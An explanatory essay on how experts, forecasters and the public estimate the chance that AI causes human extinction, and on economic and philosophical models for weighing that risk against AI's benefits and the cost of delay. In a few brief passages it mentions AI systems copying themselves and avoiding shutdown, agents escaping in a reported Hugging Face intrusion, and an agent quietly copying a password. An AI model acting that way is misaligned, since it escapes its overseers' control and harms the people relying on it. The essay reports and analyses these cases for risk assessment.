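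Insiders have seen unreleased models and know better than outsiders how well the safety work is going. This is a good reason to listen to them about the current state of alignment, but a weaker reason to trust their probabilities, which also depend on how governments, rival companies and the public would respond over ten years. Many people join a safety team because they are already worried. Marks's remark about senior staff is one employee's impression of his colleagues.

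### How the wording changes the answer

Two of the AI Impacts answers cannot both be right. The median probability was 10% that people's inability to control AI would cause extinction, but only 5% that AI advances would cause it. The first event is a case of the second, so it can't be more probable. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error and is unlikely to be chance. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the danger easier to imagine, as in the detailed scenarios that Tversky and Kahneman studied.

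Surprisingly, respondents who considered only the next 100 years gave the same median estimate as those with no time limit. They may have thought that if AI is going to destroy humanity, it will do so this century, or they may not have paid much attention to the period.

Estimates that combine extinction and disempowerment are also hard to interpret. AI Impacts acknowledges that its survey can't show how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and that some respondents' comments suggest the share is low. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which covers 59 people who attended a 2026 summit on existential risk, has the same problem. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are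 today no longer existed.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is presented. In a public survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 5% when people answered in percentages. Other participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

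This result is alarming for anyone who wants to use such figures, but it may apply less to specialists. AI Impacts argues that a researcher who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, and would have no reason to write 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest, although they had presumably come across other rare risks to compare it with. A member of the institute's staff, quoted in the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, likewise thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither group took the "1 in X" version, so nobody knows how far their answers would have fallen.

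### Who answers

The choice of respondents can affect estimates as much as the wording of the question. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The 59 summit attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. People who expect no catastrophe seldom attend events on the subject, and a commenter complained that the summit's organisers had chosen guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas. The organisers partly agreed, but said that the attendees still held a wide range of views.

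AI Impacts has a better defence against the charge that its survey attracted worried researchers. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had given the subject little or no thought, so that result cannot be due to worried researchers being keen to take part.

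But it also means that much of the 5% comes from people who had hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* finds that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. Learning more might make them worry more, but it might also be that people who are already worried are more likely to study the arguments. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of AI researchers may also include too many people who are hopeful about their own field, which would make the estimated risk too low.

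### Estimates that nobody can check

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on 1,000 days can check whether it rained on about 100 of them, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by having them define a measurable event, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is human extinction. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

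Even if humanity survived the next decade, we would learn little about how high the risk had been. Suppose the risk over that decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. Survival would lower the probability that the higher figure was right only from 50% to 47%, because survival was likely either way. Ten uneventful years would therefore be almost no evidence against Hubinger's estimate or in favour of a sceptic's.

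Harford doubts that exchanging such numbers is a good way to start discussing what to do about AI. He tells of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfectly accurate forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops. For AI, a single probability doesn't show whether the main danger is a rogue system, a dictator or a gradual loss of influence, and the remedies differ. AI Impacts claims only that its figures, even as rough guesses, disprove the common earlier assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

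### The record on AI progress

Forecasts about the technology itself can be checked against outcomes, and most underestimated its progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four concerned AI's results on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. The largest error was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

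Forecasts about research mathematics were no more accurate. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040. About a year later, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, with Claude, and volunteer mathematicians certified it in November 2026, according to *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026). The panel was right to think success more likely than not, but few of its members can have expected it so soon.

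In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds the same pattern over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow. By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters seem to have adjusted. Their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts' (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

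The record gives some reason to think the superforecasters' 0.38% is also too low. Anyone whose low estimate relied on slow progress now has a reason to raise it, and the 2026 panel thought rapid progress would multiply the risk several times. But this doesn't settle the question, because progress on tests doesn't show whether AI will seek power or whether people could stop it. Accuracy in the tournament also gives no reason to believe any participant's extinction estimate over the others'. The most accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and as individuals neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

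In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions, but this success may not carry over to a question as unusual as extinction. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks the next task is to learn how AI performance declines on less traditional questions. Estimates from the four models in the institute's ensemble ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050.

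Kauk asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The answers are not independent, because many of the models probably learned from the same surveys and articles, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. More expensive models gave higher estimates, which might reflect better judgement, but price is only a rough guide to a model's ability.

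### Why discussion barely moved the two sides

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagreed about AI risk could persuade one another. It brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration" between experts who were concerned about AI and sceptics who were mainly superforecasters. They discussed the chance that AI would, by 2100, cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the end the concerned group's median estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, and neither group had moved much towards the other.

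The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two sides. Both sides had fairly similar expectations for the next few years and disagreed mainly about what would happen after that, so near-term evidence could do little to reduce their disagreement.

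The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The dispute seems to be partly about speed and partly about whether a disaster would be permanent. Both groups thought it more likely that over 60% of people would die within a five-year period before 2100 than that humanity would never recover. The sceptics put the chance of such a death toll at 1%, about eight times the chance they gave to humanity never recovering.

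Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, came to a similar view of the dispute by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break down the arguments into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, 82% had incompatible conclusions, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs. The disagreements about existential risk came mostly from forecasts and causal claims, and much less from values or current facts.

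LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what today's AI can do. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies, and thinks AI assistants will protect people from manipulation by other AI. Yampolskiy thinks controlling a superintelligence would require complex software to run without an error for a century or more, with no second chance.

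The method is limited because podcast guests may not represent their fields, and because 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one premise that the speaker left unstated and the language models had to supply. But the result agrees with the adversarial collaboration, and it helps explain why so much discussion achieved so little. The two sides disagree about what AI will do in the 2040s, so they can't look up the answer, as they could in a dispute about current facts, or look for a compromise, as they could if their values differed. New events don't necessarily help, because each side can fit them into what it already expected. After the Hugging Face intrusion, a pessimist could point to the agents' escape and an optimist to the victim's quick recovery.

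## Weighing a small chance of extinction against likely, limited harm

Nobody can say whether a low or a high estimate of extinction risk is right, but some decisions about AI may come out the same either way. A common way to compare an unlikely disaster that would kill everyone with a smaller one that is almost certain is to calculate the expected loss of each:

expected loss = probability × number of deaths

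Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI kills 8 billion people and a 90% chance that it kills one million.

- Extinction: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 expected deaths
- Limited harm: 0.90 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 expected deaths

Extinction will probably never happen, but the expected loss from it is about 89 times that from the limited harm. The ranking reverses when the chance of extinction falls below 900,000 expected deaths from the limited harm ÷ 8 billion people, which is 0.011%, or about 1 in 8,900. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% by 2100, which is 34 times that threshold. Members of the public who answered in the form "1 in X" gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is far below the threshold and implies only about 530 expected deaths.

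The comparison changes if the limited harm keeps happening. With a 90% chance of a million deaths every year, the expected total would pass 80 million after 89 years.

The risk with the larger expected loss is not necessarily the better one to spend money on. Halving the chance of the limited harm would save 450,000 lives on average. Lowering the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9944% would save as many, but even that small reduction is possible only if somebody knows how to achieve it.

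### Counting people who are not yet born

These figures count only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent every future birth, and about 130 million babies are now born each year. The table shows how the break-even probability changes if each prevented birth counts as a lost life, assuming births would otherwise continue at today's rate.

| Who counts | Lives lost in an extinction | Chance at which the expected losses are equal |
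|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 1 in 8,900 |
| Also all future births, with each year's counting 1% less than the last | 21 billion | 1 in 23,000 |
| Also births over the next 1,000 years, counted equally | 138 billion | 1 in 153,000 |
| Also births over the next million years, counted equally | 130 trillion | 1 in 144 million |

Some philosophers would use only the top row, because they think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists. Others, known as longtermists, think protecting the far future is among the most important things people can do today. On this view, the far future can outweigh every other concern. By the bottom row's figures, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 130 million lives, so it could justify a policy that killed 100 million people now.

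Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, call this overshooting. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on an argument that would demand such extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also think governments don't need that argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

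Expected deaths leave out what people might gain from AI. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, included those gains in a model of growth and extinction. *American Economic Review: Insights* published his paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, in 2024, but the details here come from the working paper version, Jones (2023).

In the model, society uses advanced AI for some number of years, *T*. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone, so the chance of surviving the whole period is e^(−*δT*). To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

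*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is roughly 6. He assumes that AI would make consumption grow by 10% a year. If the yearly risk is above 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7%, it is best never to start.

If the risk is 1% a year, society should use AI until *v* reaches 10. How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with *γ* (gamma). When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if *γ* is 1, and a quarter as much if *γ* is 2. A higher *γ* makes life gain value faster relative to money, so society should stop sooner.

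| *γ* | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With *γ* at 1, a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth taking to become 55 times richer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice is not to use AI at all, whichever *γ* is right. Jones admits that he made up both risks, so the table is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but not as advice.

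He then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The next table gives the largest risk of extinction worth taking in this gamble and in variants where AI makes consumption infinite or halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
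|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When *γ* is 2, infinite wealth is worth only a 7.1% risk of extinction because well-being has a maximum, and on Jones's figures the average American has already reached six-sevenths of it. No amount of money can add more than the last seventh, and ordinary growth would gradually provide much of that anyway. Extra years of life don't lose value in this way. People who gain a hundred years of life gain the same thing that extinction would take from them, so the acceptable risk rises to more than a quarter.

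Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar model and find a much sharper contrast. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, the largest acceptable risk is about 45% when *γ* is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5. They prefer values above 1, which most studies of individual behaviour support. But their 0.28% depends on an implausibly high value of life. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life, the same growth and *γ* would make a risk of roughly 14% acceptable.

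Both models rely on studies of how people save or take risks with their own money and safety. Nobody has measured how much risk people would accept for humanity as a whole, so Growiec and Prettner advise treating their results with caution. They also point out that a few political leaders and company executives, who may be much more willing to take risks than the average person, will probably make the decision.

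### How much to spend on a lower risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI development will continue and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, roughly the figure US agencies use.

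If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of US economic output per head (about $85,000). If spending could remove the whole risk, it would be worth spending 5% or 6% of output every year for 20 years. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk.

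Since money probably can't remove the whole risk, his full model uses a formula for what remains. In slightly simplified notation, it is

remaining risk = *δ*₀ × [(1 − *φ*) + *φ* × (1 − *ξ*)^*X*]

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything to reduce it, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and *X* is total spending, measured in years of national output. *ξ* is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's output would eliminate. In his main case, Jones assumes a risk of 1% over ten years, with *φ* and *ξ* both at 50%. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output a year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as today's raises the best spending to 29.5% of output a year. Over 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the best spending averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, mostly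 because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

The main result is inconsistent with the model's inputs. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost each American about $134,000 and lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. With that corrected, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so people who cared only about those now alive should spend nothing. If they also counted one future generation, the first dollar would buy about $1.25 worth, which justifies some spending but far less than 29.5% of output. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

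The value of a statistical life still supports more modest spending. An extra $1 billion costs each American about $3, and it is worth spending if it lowers their chance of death by 1 in 3.4 million. That is a small reduction, and the calculation leaves out the added safety for the 96% of humanity who live elsewhere. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and should be at least 1% of US output, or more than $310 billion a year. He may be right that spending should rise, even if 1% is too much. The right amount depends on how much useful safety work there is to pay for, and his model relies on a guess about that.

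### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Philosophers use a story called Pascal's mugging to show how multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff can go wrong. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion lives if you hand it over. If you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise, the expected gain is a thousand lives, but hardly anyone thinks you should give up the wallet.

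In "Most\* small probabilities aren't pascalian", Lewis (2023) replies that this is a poor comparison for most real dangers. People routinely take precautions or buy insurance against one-in-a-million risks, and nobody thinks they are being fooled. The estimates of 0.38% or 5% for AI are thousands of times higher, and even the 1-in-8,900 break-even point is more than a hundred times higher.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what one person can do. If a researcher's whole career lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million, it would save 80 lives on average but would almost certainly make no difference. A commenter on *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* says that cancer research produces meaningful breakthroughs every year, while in AI safety it is harder both to make a difference and to know whether you have. This may be a good reason for someone to choose cancer research, but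 it is a weaker reason for a government or a large AI company to neglect the risk, because their decisions can change it much more.

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) explains why ignoring small probabilities also leads to trouble. Imagine that you are certain to save a million people, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of saving a thousand times as many. That seems a good trade. But if you accept 10,000 trades like this in a row, you end up with about a 1-in-22,000 chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and otherwise you save nobody. Your only options are to accept this reckless result, to refuse one of the trades and give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, or to say that each trade is an improvement but all of them together are not. Nobody has found a comfortable answer, but we can decide what to do about a 1% risk without one.

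### Are the estimates too uncertain to multiply?

Uncertainty about a risk doesn't make it zero. This is the reply to a more practical objection, that multiplying a guessed probability by 8 billion only produces another guess. If you think there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 10%, and that otherwise there is no risk, you should use a probability of 1%. In the example at the start, extinction would still have the larger expected loss if you gave the 1% estimate only a 1-in-80 chance of being right and thought the risk was otherwise zero.

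Averaging estimates this way gives the most alarming ones the most influence, even when the evidence for them is weak. For example, a 1-in-100 chance that Yampolskiy's 99% estimate is right adds about one percentage point to the average. Anyone who uses such an average has to decide how much weight each estimate deserves, and a confident tone doesn't justify more weight.

Estimating how much an action would help is often even harder. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 extra years of healthy life, while research on preventing pandemics might help to avert an existential catastrophe. If the 8 billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, the research would need to lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 32 million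 to match the health programmes. Nobody could measure such a small change, whereas researchers can check whether a health programme works.

It therefore makes sense to look for decisions that would be the same across a wide range of risk estimates. A cheap safety test is worth running whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. The case for a worldwide halt to AI development depends much more on the estimate, because a halt would have large downsides of its own.

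### What delay costs

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If medicine kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately, with a chance *x* of killing everyone, would then raise average life expectancy if

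(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. When he allows for this, the best policy becomes more cautious.

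Deployment can also be delayed rather than abandoned. At 170,000 deaths a day, a year's delay would lead to at most 62 million additional deaths, or 0.8% of the world's population. This upper limit assumes that superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. By this count, a year of safety work is worth the wait if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous, because they can then study that system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. If ordinary medicine or less capable AI made it possible to slow ageing first, it would be worth waiting much longer.

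Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so in his calculations extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. When critics raised this in LessWrong's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* discussion, he said he would not argue that this view was correct, only that it might be part of a correct view. Even if only existing people count, their interests differ, because a dying patient has little to lose from an early launch, while a healthy child could lose a whole life and could easily wait.

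### If later centuries are dangerous too

Longtermists usually assume that if humanity survives AI, it will go on to have a very long future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks the present is very dangerous has less reason to assume this. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future after this century is then

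*v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the expected value of the future is only four centuries of human life, compared with 999 centuries if the risk is 0.1%.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. They are two percentage points more likely to reach a future worth five centuries (the next one, plus the four expected to follow), so they gain a tenth of a century. Cutting a 2% risk by a tenth gains the same amount, because the improvement is smaller but the future is worth proportionally more. In this model, even removing all of this century's risk can't be worth more than one extra century. That is a large benefit, but far smaller than the trillions of lives in longtermist arguments.

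The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century, because humanity will probably be destroyed before the danger ends. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom or wealth will make the future so much safer, but he sets aside the possibility that AI could do so.

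*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that the danger from superintelligence may be of this temporary kind. If humanity survives its arrival, the risk may not return, and a friendly superintelligence might protect people from other threats. The long-run risk is also uncertain. If later centuries are equally likely to all have a 20% risk or all have a 0.1% risk, the average value of the future is about 500 centuries, whereas using the average risk of about 10% would give only nine. Most of that value comes from the low-risk case, so even a modest chance of a safe future makes preventing extinction far more valuable than in Thorstad's simplest model.

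Thorstad's argument is strongest against claims that reducing existential risk is astronomically important. It does not affect the comparison of 80 million expected deaths with 900,000, because everyone counted in it is already alive.

### Precaution

Some people would weigh extinction more heavily than its expected death toll. Suppose an AI system would save two million lives over 20 years through better medicine but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. The expected loss is 800,000 lives, so on average the system saves more people than it kills. A strict precautionary rule would still forbid it until its developers had shown that it could not cause extinction.

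Jones acknowledges that his first model treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as just as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies. Many people feel, with good reason, that the second is worse, because extinction leaves nobody to recover. Accounting for this would lower the risks his model allows.

A strict rule against risking any catastrophe would forbid both allowing AI and banning it, because a ban could also have terrible outcomes. Bostrom warns that a ban could move AI development into secret military programmes, or lead governments to build a system of control that later becomes tyrannical.

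A milder rule is to demand stronger evidence before taking an irreversible step. Expected value often supports this too. In the medical example, a six-month delay for testing would lead to about 50,000 more deaths. The delay would be justified if the tests led to changes that removed more than a sixteenth of the risk. Bostrom also finds that tests improve the expected outcome, because developers can launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This works only if they are willing to delay a profitable product when the results are bad.

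### Measures that make sense on both views

Governments can avoid much of this argument by starting with measures, such as pandemic surveillance, that are worth their cost even if AI never threatens humanity. Suppose the United States spent an extra $10 billion a year on testing waste water, sequencing unusual pathogens and sharing the results quickly. At $10 million a life, the programme would pay for itself by preventing 1,000 American deaths a year. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, so preventing 1% of the deaths in a pandemic of that size every 13 years would be enough. Natural diseases alone could therefore justify the money. If the programme also detected a pathogen designed with AI, it would protect against a much worse disaster at no extra cost.

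Incident reporting is even cheaper. If AI failures cost businesses and the public $10 billion a year, a $100 million reporting system would pay for itself if it prevented 1% of the damage, for instance by warning other companies about a flaw before it affected them. The reports would also help researchers judge whether AI systems seek power. To serve both purposes, the reports have to cover near misses as well as expensive accidents, since an agent that quietly copies a password and never uses it causes no damage an insurer would notice.
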